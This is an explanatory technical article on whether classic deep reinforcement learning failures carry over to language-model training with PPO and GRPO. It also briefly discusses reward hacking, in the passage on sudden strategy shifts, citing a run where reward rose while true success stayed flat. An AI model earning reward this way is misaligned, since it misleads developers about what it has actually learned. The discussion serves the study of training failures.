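# Whether the instabilities of classic deep reinforcement learning carry over to language models

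## How training a language model by reinforcement differs from training a game agent

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. During the 2010s, researchers combined RL with neural networks to train agents that started from random weights and learned to play Atari games or make simulated robots run. Such training has a reputation for sudden failure. An agent that has been scoring well may quickly lose its skill, settle into one narrow routine, or find a way to earn reward that its designers never intended. Since 2019, developers have applied closely related algorithms to large language models, first to fit them to human preferences and later to improve their mathematics, programming and tool use. It is unclear whether the same instabilities occur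 in language models, which start RL with many abilities already learned from pretraining on large amounts of text and are often penalised for drifting away from their starting point.

### The loop and the policy gradient

An RL agent observes a state, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The thermostat starts by switching the heater at random and learns to heat the room when it is cold. It has learned a policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$, given the weights $\theta$.

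For a language model, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the policy is the next-token probabilities the model already computes. The reward comes either from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer, or from a program that checks whether the answer is right. Training with such a program is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

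The algorithms in question all follow the policy gradient, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, estimate by averaging over a batch of $N$ sampled actions:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The policy update makes each sampled action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse, in proportion to the difference, which is called the advantage, $\hat A_t$. Classic algorithms usually compute the advantage with a value network, which predicts how much reward is still to come from a given state, so a bad prediction leads directly to a bad policy update.

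The formula holds only for actions sampled from the current policy, and after one update the current policy is no longer the one that produced the samples. Collecting new samples every time is slow. Yet when Schulman and colleagues made repeated updates on the same samples, the policy often changed so much that it broke. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), permits the reuse and limits the damage. It tracks the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ between an action's present probability and its probability at the time of sampling, and maximises

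$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

PPO's clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability further once it has moved far enough in the desired direction. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good action gets no further push after becoming 20% more likely than it was, though updates driven by other samples can still carry its probability past the limit. On seven simulated-robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The average without clipping fell below the random policy's score because of very poor results on one task, a running robot called half-cheetah.

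The value network is awkward for language models. It is typically about as large as the policy, and because the reward usually arrives only with the last token, accurate predictions at every earlier token are hard to learn. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gave these reasons for dropping it and introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and scores each one against the group:

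$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An answer counts as good if it scores above the average answer to the same prompt, and every token in it receives the same credit. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of 16 answers are right. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success has a large effect on the weights. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This is why *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains only on groups that contain at least one right and one wrong answer.

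### Entropy, KL divergence and off-policy data

Entropy measures how random the policy is in a given state:

$$H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Language models start RL with low entropy, meaning that they put most of their probability on a few tokens. A model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and one that gives 99% to one of them has an entropy of 0.06. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) measured a 7-billion-parameter Llama model before RL. They found that, after the first token of an answer, about 60% of the probability was on the most likely token and more than 90% was on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000.

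Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. In language-model training the comparison is usually with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that is normally the starting model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

If the reference model gives two tokens 50% each and the policy moves to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37. Dropping one of the tokens altogether raises it only to 0.69. Moving probability onto a token that the reference model almost never produces can cost far more. Developers use the quantity to charge the policy for drifting. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the KL-penalised reward is

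$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reward for an answer is its score minus a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, that grows as the answer becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. The original form of GRPO subtracts the divergence from the training objective instead of from the reward. The penalised objective has a known optimum, which is a reweighting of the reference model's answers, though a finite training run may not reach it.

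Clipping restrains how fast the policy changes by comparing it with the version that generated the latest batch, while the KL penalty restrains how far it moves in total, provided that the reference model stays fixed. The penalty's strength varies widely, and only some current recipes use it to keep a language model near its starting point. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference changed about 25 times over 10,400 steps. Among other recipes for reasoning models, *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* omit the penalty to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it.

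Data are on-policy when the policy that generated them is the same as the policy under training, and off-policy when the two differ. For language models the difference has two sources, which Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, separate by splitting the probability ratio for each token:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}} = \frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}} \times \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}$$

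Here $\mu$ stands for the probabilities that the answer-generating software computes and $\pi$ for those that the training software computes. The two programs compute slightly different probabilities even with identical weights, and the first factor measures this training-inference mismatch. The second factor measures policy lag, the change in the weights since the model produced the sample. To measure the factors separately, developers need the training software's probabilities at the old weights. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this result to Guan and colleagues.

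Policy lag also occurs in language-model training. In the experiments of Schulman and colleagues, the policy went through 320 updates between samplings on robot tasks but only 12 on Atari. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL directly on its pretrained base model, went through 16 updates per batch of 8,192 answers, while Ahmadian and colleagues made 2 per batch. A large reasoning run can therefore make more updates between samplings than an Atari agent, although the DeepSeek run used each answer once and the Atari agent used each sample three times. The clip can also be far looser for language models. In the first RL stage of the later DeepSeek-R1 model, $\epsilon$ was 10, so a token in a good answer could become eleven times as likely before the clip acted, and a token in a bad answer was never clipped. DeepSeek-AI warned that a lower value cuts off the gradient for many tokens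 and that a higher one may cause instability.

### The two settings side by side

The left-hand column below describes PPO agents on Atari and on MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind the robot tasks.

| | Atari or MuJoCo agent | Pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained on text, often also fine-tuned on example answers |
| Action space | A few joystick moves, or continuous joint forces | Tens of thousands of tokens, with most probability on a handful |
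| When reward arrives | During play, often at every step | Usually once, at the end of the answer |
| Value network | Yes | Yes with PPO, no with GRPO |
| Who generates the states | The game or physics engine | Mostly the model, whose own tokens become its next state; also tools or users in interactive tasks |
| Number of updates | About 117,000 (Atari) or 156,000 (MuJoCo) | From about 400 to about 10,000 in the runs described here |
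| Reference model | None | Often a frozen copy of the starting model; sometimes replaced during the run, sometimes absent |

Under the published settings, a game agent gets more than 100,000 updates. A MuJoCo run has one million timesteps in batches of 2,048, and the algorithm goes through each batch's 32 mini-batches ten times, which makes about 156,000 updates. An Atari run has ten million timesteps and makes 12 updates for every 1,024 of them, or about 117,000 in total. Language models have been trained with far fewer. Ahmadian and colleagues trained their Pythia models for 393 to 600 steps, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 10,400. These counts matter most for damage that builds up slowly and less for damage from a single bad update. A single language-model update can also draw on a very large amount of text. Each one for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 512 answers of up to 32,768 tokens, and later up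 to 65,536.

Pretrained models also vary widely as starting points for RL. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that RL applied straight to a base model hardly converged. The paper's explanation is that the model followed instructions so poorly that nearly every answer scored low, which led to unstable updates and collapse. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also started from a base model with no fine-tuning on examples, but its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Since both models were pretrained, the different outcomes more likely depended on whether the starting model already produced enough good answers for the reward to distinguish them from bad ones, though the runs differed in many other ways.

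When RL works, it may leave most of the pretrained model's token choices unchanged. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) counted the positions in a trained model's answers where the token differed from the base model's top choice. There were substantially fewer of these positions after RL than after supervised training on example answers or on another model's outputs. An agent that starts from random weights has no comparable set of good choices to preserve.

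### Three kinds of sudden shift

A sudden shift is a change in performance or behaviour that happens within a small share of the training run. The term covers three different events.

Collapse is a sharp loss of reward or task performance from which the run does not recover by itself. It is the easiest instability to notice because the reward curve falls.

Narrowing means that the policy's entropy drops until its samples are nearly identical. Reward may stay level or even rise while this happens. The harm comes later, because a policy that always does the same thing has nothing new to learn from. Under GRPO, identical answers to a prompt give no learning signal. Schulman and colleagues added a small entropy bonus in their Atari runs to keep the agent exploring.

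When a policy changes strategy, it still earns reward competently but does so in a different way. The change may be welcome. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in passages where the model re-examined its own work, and DeepSeek-AI took this as a sign of a new style of reasoning. The change may also be reward hacking, in which the policy earns reward in a way the designers did not intend. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* shows a run in which reward kept climbing while the actual success rate stayed flat or low, so the run would have looked healthy to anyone watching only the reward.

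Collapse and reward hacking need separate treatment because they can have different causes. A collapse may come from the mechanics of the update, which pretraining and clipping could plausibly stabilize. Reward hacking requires a gap between the reward and what the designers wanted, and a better starting model doesn't close that gap and may even find it sooner. Zheng and colleagues therefore call training stable only if the score rises and the model's internal state, which they track through entropy and the training-inference KL divergence, changes smoothly.

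### What it means for a failure to carry over

A failure of game agents carries over to language models if the same causes produce it in both. The best evidence is an experiment in which adding a suspected cause produces the failure and removing it stops the failure, with everything else unchanged.

Similar training curves can have different causes in game agents and language models. The accuracy and answer length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero both jumped at step 8,200, just after its developers doubled the maximum answer length. On a graph, this resembles a game agent discovering a new trick. Falling entropy is also ambiguous. A game agent with random weights starts out choosing almost at random and has to lose entropy to learn anything, so the fall can be ordinary learning. A language model has lost most of its entropy before RL begins, so the same fall can be the start of trouble.

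The oversized updates that PPO was designed to prevent are a fairer test of whether instabilities carry over. They can occur when training repeatedly updates on old samples without limiting the probability ratio. If a language-model run breaks down under both conditions and recovers when its developers restore the limit, the failure has carried over. If the run does equally well without the limit, either one of the conditions was missing or something about the language model offset their effect, and finding out which requires another experiment.

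Findings so far support three views. The first is that pretraining removes most of the danger. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a strong starting model makes destructive updates unlikely and many of PPO's safeguards unnecessary. The second is that the old failures return when training becomes long, interactive or more off-policy. Zheng and colleagues, for example, found clipping essential again once they made several updates per batch. The third is that language models fail for reasons that don't apply to small game agents. For example, mixture-of-experts models route each token through a few of their many sub-networks, and may pick different ones in training than in generation.

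## Sudden failures measured in game and control agents

Sudden failures in game and robot agents have different causes. Some occur only when a value network trains on its own predictions, while others have appeared in PPO agents because training went on long enough. The evidence is stronger for some mechanisms, where an intervention removed the failure, than for others, where there is only a correlation.

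### Diverging value estimates

Many game agents learn values by bootstrapping, which means that the training target for one state contains the network's own estimate for the next state:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, v(s')$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training can become unstable when an update that raises the estimate for $s$ also raises the estimate for $s'$, because the target then moves away as the network approaches it.

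*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can run out of control, using an older example with two states and a single weight $w$. The estimate is $w$ in the first state and $2w$ in the second, the first state leads to the second, and every reward is zero, so the correct weight is zero. Suppose $w = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The first state's estimate is 1 but its target is 1.98, so the update raises $w$, which raises the target again. Updating only the first state changes $w$ in proportion to $(2\gamma - 1)w$, so $w$ grows without limit for any $\gamma$ above one half. An agent that updated states in proportion to its visits would update the second state more often, and those updates would pull $w$ back to zero.

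The divergence requires bootstrapping, off-policy data, and function approximation together. Function approximation here means that one weight serves several states. Sutton and Barto named this combination the deadly triad. Divergence does not require a deep network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another small example, due to Baird, that diverges with linear function approximation.

The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many Atari games, has all three ingredients. It estimates the value of each joystick move, bootstraps from the best next move, and trains on stored experience from older policies. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of it under 336 settings on 57 games, three times each. They limited the rewards so that no true value could exceed 100, and counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate did. Plain Q-learning showed soft divergence in 61% of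 runs. Double Q-learning corrects a tendency to overestimate and takes its targets from a separate, rarely updated copy of the network (a target network). It showed soft divergence in about 10% of runs. A variant with the correction but without the separate copy for evaluation did so in 33%.

The other ingredients also affected how often runs diverged. When plain Q-learning bootstrapped after ten steps instead of one, the share of diverging runs fell from 94% to 21%. Sampling transitions with large errors more heavily, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the share from 52% to 77%. Larger networks diverged somewhat more often than small ones, contrary to the researchers' prediction, but they also produced the best scores.

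No run diverged without bound. Estimates often climbed past a million and then shrank back to plausible values. Runs with unrealistic estimates tended to play badly, but this is a correlation. Some agents with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well, apparently because they still ranked the moves roughly correctly. The interventions therefore provide stronger evidence about what causes the divergence than about how much it harms play.

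Other methods can also stabilise training. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) analysed when an update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest error in the value estimates. An algorithm built on that analysis trained stably on MuJoCo robots without a target network. The choice of loss seems to matter too. *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* examined a pattern in which the curvature of the loss rises to the point where gradient descent should diverge and then stays near it. The loss therefore fluctuates but still falls in the long run. The pattern was strong in DQN, whose loss is quadratic for small errors, and absent in C51, a related agent trained with a cross-entropy loss.

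### Policy churn

A single update changes much more of a DQN agent's behaviour than most practitioners expect. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 15 Atari games and compared the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value, before and after one update. It changed in about 9% of states for a double Q-learning agent and 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with memory. The double Q-learning agent trained on only 32 transitions per update, so nearly all of the change was in states outside the batch. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

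The preferred move in an average state changes about a million times over the ten million updates of a full run. Much of this cannot be improvement, since in Pong the preferred move still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent was arguably playing optimally.

Schaul and colleagues then looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time partway through training. Churn stayed high when they held the data fixed, and also when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the returns the agent had actually received. The second result rules out the deadly triad as the main explanation. Churn dropped sharply only when they restricted learning to a linear function. In a separate test, a training method that widened the gap between the best and second-best action also reduced it substantially. These results fit a simple explanation, in which an update in one state also changes the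 values in others through the shared network. Where two actions have nearly equal values, a small change is enough to reverse their order and make a greedy policy switch from one to the other.

The agents benefited from churn, which is not in itself a failure. In many games they learned well without any deliberately random moves, because the constant switching made them try different things. Letting an agent act with an old copy of its network removed most of the churn from its behaviour. When the researchers did this and also removed the random moves, performance often collapsed. Schaul and colleagues hypothesise that churn may also help to explain why a strong agent can deteriorate when it trains further on data from its own fixed policy.

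### Cliffs in the reward surface

Policy-gradient agents can also lose reward when a single update moves their weights too far. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, moved the weights of partly trained policies along the estimated gradient and measured the reward at points along the way. In almost all of their 27 environments, they sometimes found a cliff, where reward stays level or rises for a short distance and then drops sharply.

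To test whether the cliffs seen on the graphs affect training, the researchers picked 12 checkpoints where the gradient pointed towards a cliff and 12 where it did not. From each, they took a few training steps with PPO and with A2C (advantage actor-critic), an older policy-gradient algorithm without clipping, and measured reward over 1,000 episodes before and after. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and 2,048 steps of data per update from each copy of the environment, A2C lost 7.0% of its reward at the cliff checkpoints and gained 4.4% at the others. PPO lost 0.2% at the cliff checkpoints and 0.1% at the others. A2C lost reward at the cliffs under all eight settings tested, while PPO's average change never exceeded 0.4% in either direction.

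This result does not prove that clipping keeps PPO away from cliffs, though it is often read that way. PPO gained almost nothing at the ordinary checkpoints either, so it may have been safe mainly because it barely changed the policy. Sullivan and colleagues did not isolate which part of PPO made the difference. They also varied the step size so that the agents would reach the cliffs, and they aimed to show that cliffs can hurt training, whether or not this is common in practice. The worst average loss was 8.5%, which is far from a collapse.

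PPO policies can be very sensitive to a single update. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) took trained policies for four simulated robots, updated each one with many different minibatches, and recorded the return after each update. For the two-legged Walker2D, the returns had a standard deviation of 799. They then trained agents whose value network predicted the whole distribution of returns, and penalised predictions with extreme tails, which cut the standard deviation to 196. The penalty also narrowed the spread for two other robots, but widened it from 265 to 413 for the half-cheetah. They argue that the penalty helps where the value network tracks the effect of updates poorly. The correlation between variation in the network's predictions and variation in the actual returns was 0.20 for Walker2D and 0.74 for the half-cheetah.

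A cliff-like drop in reward therefore requires a task in which a small change in the weights greatly changes the reward, and an update large enough to reach the drop.

### Adam and the collapse of PPO in long runs

A different failure appears only when PPO trains for longer than usual. Dohare, Lan and Mahmood demonstrated it in 2023, and Dohare and colleagues showed it again in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) with a simulated ant that had to run forwards. Average performance over 30 runs rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. The floor and the task stayed the same throughout, so a change in the environment did not cause the failure. Schulman and colleagues had stopped their robot runs at one million steps, well before this ant began to decline.

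One suspect is Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Under the default settings the first average decays by 10% per update and the second by only 0.1%. Suppose the gradient suddenly becomes much larger and stays there. After $t$ updates, the size of the step relative to its eventual size is

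$$\frac{1 - 0.9^t}{\sqrt{1 - 0.999^t}}$$

The ratio peaks at about 6.6 after 12 updates, so for a short while Adam takes steps more than six times too large. If both averages decay at the same rate, the ratio never exceeds 1.

*Adam on Local Time* (2024) reported that gradients do grow in this way during RL. It proposed a version of Adam that avoids the oversized steps, which improved results on Atari and on Craftax, another game benchmark. Dohare and colleagues recommended speeding up the second average to match the first. Moalla, Miele and colleagues tested that advice on PPO in *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), and also tried resetting both averages after every batch of data. On Atari, both changes left the network in better condition, but neither prevented collapse. Similarly, when the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps, the simulated ant did much better with a specially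 tuned Adam than with the default, but its performance still deteriorated after the first two changes. Adam evidently makes the collapse worse but isn't its only cause.

Growing weights may also cause collapse. In *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024) limited every weight to a multiple of its initial range and left the rest of PPO unchanged. In the MuJoCo tasks where PPO with Adam had collapsed, average performance over 30 runs now kept improving. The limit also kept the KL divergence between successive policies small, whereas without it the divergence rose during training despite PPO's own clipping. This is good interventional evidence that large weights contribute to collapse, at least in networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. PPO did not collapse in every task, and the evidence covers only those where it did.

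The average curves in these experiments mostly slope downwards over millions of steps. Individual runs may still have dropped suddenly, since abrupt falls at different times would produce the same average.

### Dormant neurons and partial resets

As the ant's performance collapsed, most of the units in its network fell silent. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had studied this in DQN. They scored each neuron by its average activation relative to the other $H$ neurons in its layer,

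$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x |h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_k \mathbb{E}_x |h_k(x)|}$$

and called it dormant if the score was at or below a small threshold. The share of dormant neurons grew steadily during training, and neurons that had gone dormant mostly stayed that way.

The control experiments suggest that changing training targets are the main cause. In an image classifier with fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell over time, but it jumped each time the researchers shuffled the labels. A DQN agent learning from a fixed dataset still accumulated dormant neurons, so the buildup doesn't require changing inputs. The number fell when the agent was trained on fixed random targets instead of its own changing estimates.

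Removing the dormant neurons made no difference to the agent's current play, but the network had trouble when it had to learn something new. Sokar and colleagues trained a network with many dormant neurons to imitate a good agent, and its performance got worse, while a network with fresh random weights kept improving. This is a loss of plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data.

Making more updates per step of play produced more dormant neurons and lower scores. To test whether dormancy caused the lower scores, the researchers used a method called ReDo, which periodically gives dormant neurons new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. On 17 Atari games, ReDo prevented the collapse that otherwise followed when they raised the number of updates per step from 0.25 to as many as 2. Dormancy is therefore a likely cause of that collapse, although the new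 random weights may also help in other ways.

Full resets of selected neurons, as in continual backpropagation and ReDo, can upset a long run. In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) trained PPO on a simulated ant for 400 million steps and changed the friction of the floor every 20 million. Their method measures each neuron's usefulness by the size of its gradients. Every 1,000 updates, it moves the weights of the less useful neurons 1.5% of the way towards new random values, and moves those of the more useful neurons by less. The table gives the average of the middle half of 15 runs.

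| Method | Peak return | Return after 400 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, no resets | 8,034 | −1,921 |
| ReDo | 6,459 | 3,883 |
| Continual backpropagation | 7,495 | 5,643 |
| Partial resets | 8,380 | 7,494 |

The researchers defined collapse as a drop of at least 8,000 from an earlier peak, lasting at least 4 million steps. No run with partial resets collapsed by this measure, or when they lowered the threshold to 4,000. At the lower threshold, more than 40% of runs collapsed with Adam and with each of the full-reset methods.

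Partial resets clearly removed the failure in this setting, but it is less clear why. They kept neurons active and also kept gradients and weights smaller, and McCutcheon and colleagues say they have not identified the causal path. Collecting more data before each round of updates only delayed the collapse. The policy network was tiny, with four layers of 32 units, and the changing friction made the task harder than an ordinary one. Ordinary Adam did about as well as the reset methods on single robot-arm tasks lasting 2 million steps, with a different algorithm.

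### Why clipping stops working when features collapse

PPO's collapse is surprising because its clipping is meant to prevent drastic changes in the policy. Moalla and colleagues traced the problem to the network's features, the activations of its last hidden layer. They measured feature rank, the smallest number of dimensions that accounts for 99% of the variation in the features across a batch. A high rank means the network represents different states differently.

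The policy's feature rank declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight MuJoCo set-ups (four robots, each with two types of neuron). Performance collapsed in three of the six games and with three of the four robots. More passes over each batch made the rank decline sooner, but agents with fewer passes also collapsed if they trained for long enough. In the Atari game Phoenix, the value network's rank was still high when the policy failed, so the value network did not cause that collapse.

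Clipping limits only each sample's own push, and updates for other states can carry an action past the limit because all states share the same weights. The last layer of the network multiplies the features $\phi(s)$ by a set of weights for each action $a$ to get a score $z_a(s)$, and the scores determine the probabilities. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_a(y)$ is the push that a sample from state $y$ gives to the score of action $a$, a step on that sample changes the score in state $x$ by

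$$\Delta z_a(x) = \eta\, g_a(y)\;\phi(y)\cdot\phi(x)$$

When the features of the two states are nearly perpendicular, the product $\phi(y)\cdot\phi(x)$ is close to zero and the update barely affects $x$. PPO relies on this being roughly true. As the rank falls, the features of different states line up, and an update for any state changes the policy in all of them.

Moalla and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which only one feature is left. Suppose its value is 1 in state $x$ and 0.5 in state $y$, two actions start at 50% each, and the first action turned out well in both states. With a 20% limit, clipping should stop that action's probability at 60%. The probability reaches 60% first in $x$, and the sample from $x$ then stops contributing to the gradient. The sample from $y$ still contributes, and each update that raises the action's probability in $y$ also raises it in $x$. When the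 probability reaches 60% in $y$, it is 69% in $x$. If the feature's value in $y$ were only 0.1, the probability in $x$ would reach 98%, even with clipping applied throughout. If the feature has opposite signs in the two states, each sample's updates lower the action's probability in the other state and can take it below its starting value.

Real runs showed the same breakdown. Around the time of collapse, probability ratios went far beyond the clipping limits. By then most neurons in the last hidden layer were dead, so the policy gave nearly equal probabilities to all actions, and these were almost the same in every state. Its entropy was therefore high, the opposite of what happens when a policy narrows to a few actions. The network had also lost much of its ability to fit new targets, which would explain why it did not recover.

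In healthy networks, however, feature rank and the size of the clipping violations showed no significant correlation, so the link that holds near the collapse may not hold earlier. To test whether the features mattered, Moalla and colleagues added a penalty on how far the inputs to the last hidden layer's neurons moved during each round of updates. The penalty raised the rank, reduced the violations, and eliminated collapse in the Atari games Phoenix and NameThisGame. Because it changed all three at once, the experiment supports the whole chain of events better than any single step. Letting the policy and value networks share their features also helped in these two games, but it made things worse in Gravitar, where rewards are rare.

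More varied data can offset some of the damage from repeated passes. In *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that increasing the number of passes from four to eight lowered PPO's scores on ten Atari games, and that doubling the number of games played in parallel made up the loss. Agents with more parallel games also had higher feature rank, fewer dormant neurons and smaller weights. The experiment shows that the data affect the score, but the link between these network differences and the better scores is only a correlation.

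*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) found that PPO's clipping was also not enough when the environment changed gradually. But a long run can stall for other reasons. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) cites work by Beukman and colleagues in which PPO stopped improving because each batch had become a poor guide to the true objective. The agents of Moalla and colleagues used small networks without normalisation layers, weight decay or the Transformer architecture of language models, so their results do not show what happens in larger networks.

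### What each failure requires

| Mechanism | Required ingredient | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging value estimates (the deadly triad) | A value network that bootstraps from its own estimates, shares weights across states and trains on off-policy data | Interventions on each ingredient changed the rate of divergence; the link to poor play is a correlation |
| Policy churn | A deep network whose updates spill over to other states, and a greedy choice between actions of nearly equal value | Linear learning and wider gaps between actions reduced churn; its role in collapse is a hypothesis |
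| Reward cliffs | A task where small weight changes greatly alter reward, and a step long enough to cross the edge | A2C lost reward at cliffs and PPO did not; no test isolated clipping as the reason |
| Adam-related collapse of PPO | Long training in which gradients grow faster than Adam's second average adjusts, together with growing weights | Changing Adam helped only partly; limiting the weights removed the collapse in the tasks shown |
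| Dormant neurons | Targets that keep moving, made worse by many updates per step of data | Fixed targets reduced dormancy; full resets prevented collapse in DQN and partial resets did so in PPO |
| Feature-rank collapse in PPO | Long training or many passes over each batch, with nothing to stop the features of different states from lining up | A penalty on feature change removed the collapse in two Atari games |

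## The view that pretraining removes most of the danger

Every failure in the table above depends on particular conditions, and some researchers argue that language-model training mostly lacks them because the policy is already good when RL begins. Ahmadian and colleagues made this argument most clearly in 2024, when RL on language models usually meant fitting them to human preferences. They argued that PPO was built for agents whose updates are large enough to be destructive, and that a much simpler algorithm works better for a pretrained model.

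### Why a concentrated policy should train smoothly

Ahmadian and colleagues expected a fine-tuned model to have less noisy gradients and smaller updates because it puts most of its probability on a few tokens. They also noted that earlier reports of simple policy gradients failing on text involved models with random or weak starting weights.

A short calculation shows the effect. Suppose the model computes a score $z_a$ for each token $a$, turns the scores into probabilities and samples one token. Before multiplication by the advantage, the average squared size of the push on the scores is

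$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\lVert \nabla_z \log \pi(a)\rVert^2\right] = 1-\sum_a \pi(a)^2$$

An agent that chooses evenly among 18 joystick moves scores 0.94. A model that gives 99% to one token and 1% to another scores 0.02, so the average sample barely changes the policy where the next token is nearly certain. The Llama model put about 60% on its top token on average, so its average score over all positions is at most 0.64, and lower if many positions are nearly certain.

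These are averages, and a concentrated policy can still produce large pushes on rare samples. In the 99% case, sampling the unlikely token gives a push with a squared size of 1.96, almost ten thousand times that of the push from sampling the likely one. Game agents also concentrate their probability as they learn, so the contrast with language models is greatest at the start of training.

### What the 2024 tests found

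Ahmadian and colleagues tested the argument on Pythia and Llama models of about 7 billion parameters, using a learned reward model for two tasks, summarising forum posts and holding helpful and harmless conversations. They started with the way PPO estimates advantages:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate relies on the value network's prediction one token ahead. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward received minus the prediction for the current state. Lower settings reduce noise but introduce bias wherever the value network is wrong. Game agents commonly use 0.95. On the Llama conversation task, reward rose with each increase in $\lambda$, from 0 to 0.5, 0.95 and 1, so bias was evidently a bigger problem than noise.

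Removing PPO's clipping made little difference. The clip had been active on less than 5% of the loss per batch on average. When the researchers also removed the probability ratio, which reduces PPO to the plain policy gradient, performance improved slightly. But they made only two updates per batch, so the policy had little chance to drift from the version that generated the samples. The test shows that clipping was unnecessary under those conditions, but not whether it would matter with more updates per batch.

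They then compared complete algorithms. REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient methods, treats the whole answer as a single action here and subtracts a running average of past rewards from each new reward. Its leave-one-out version samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others, much as GRPO does. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer.

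| Algorithm | Summaries, Pythia | Conversation, Pythia | Conversation, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Plain policy gradient, token by token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, whole answer | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| REINFORCE leave-one-out, four answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

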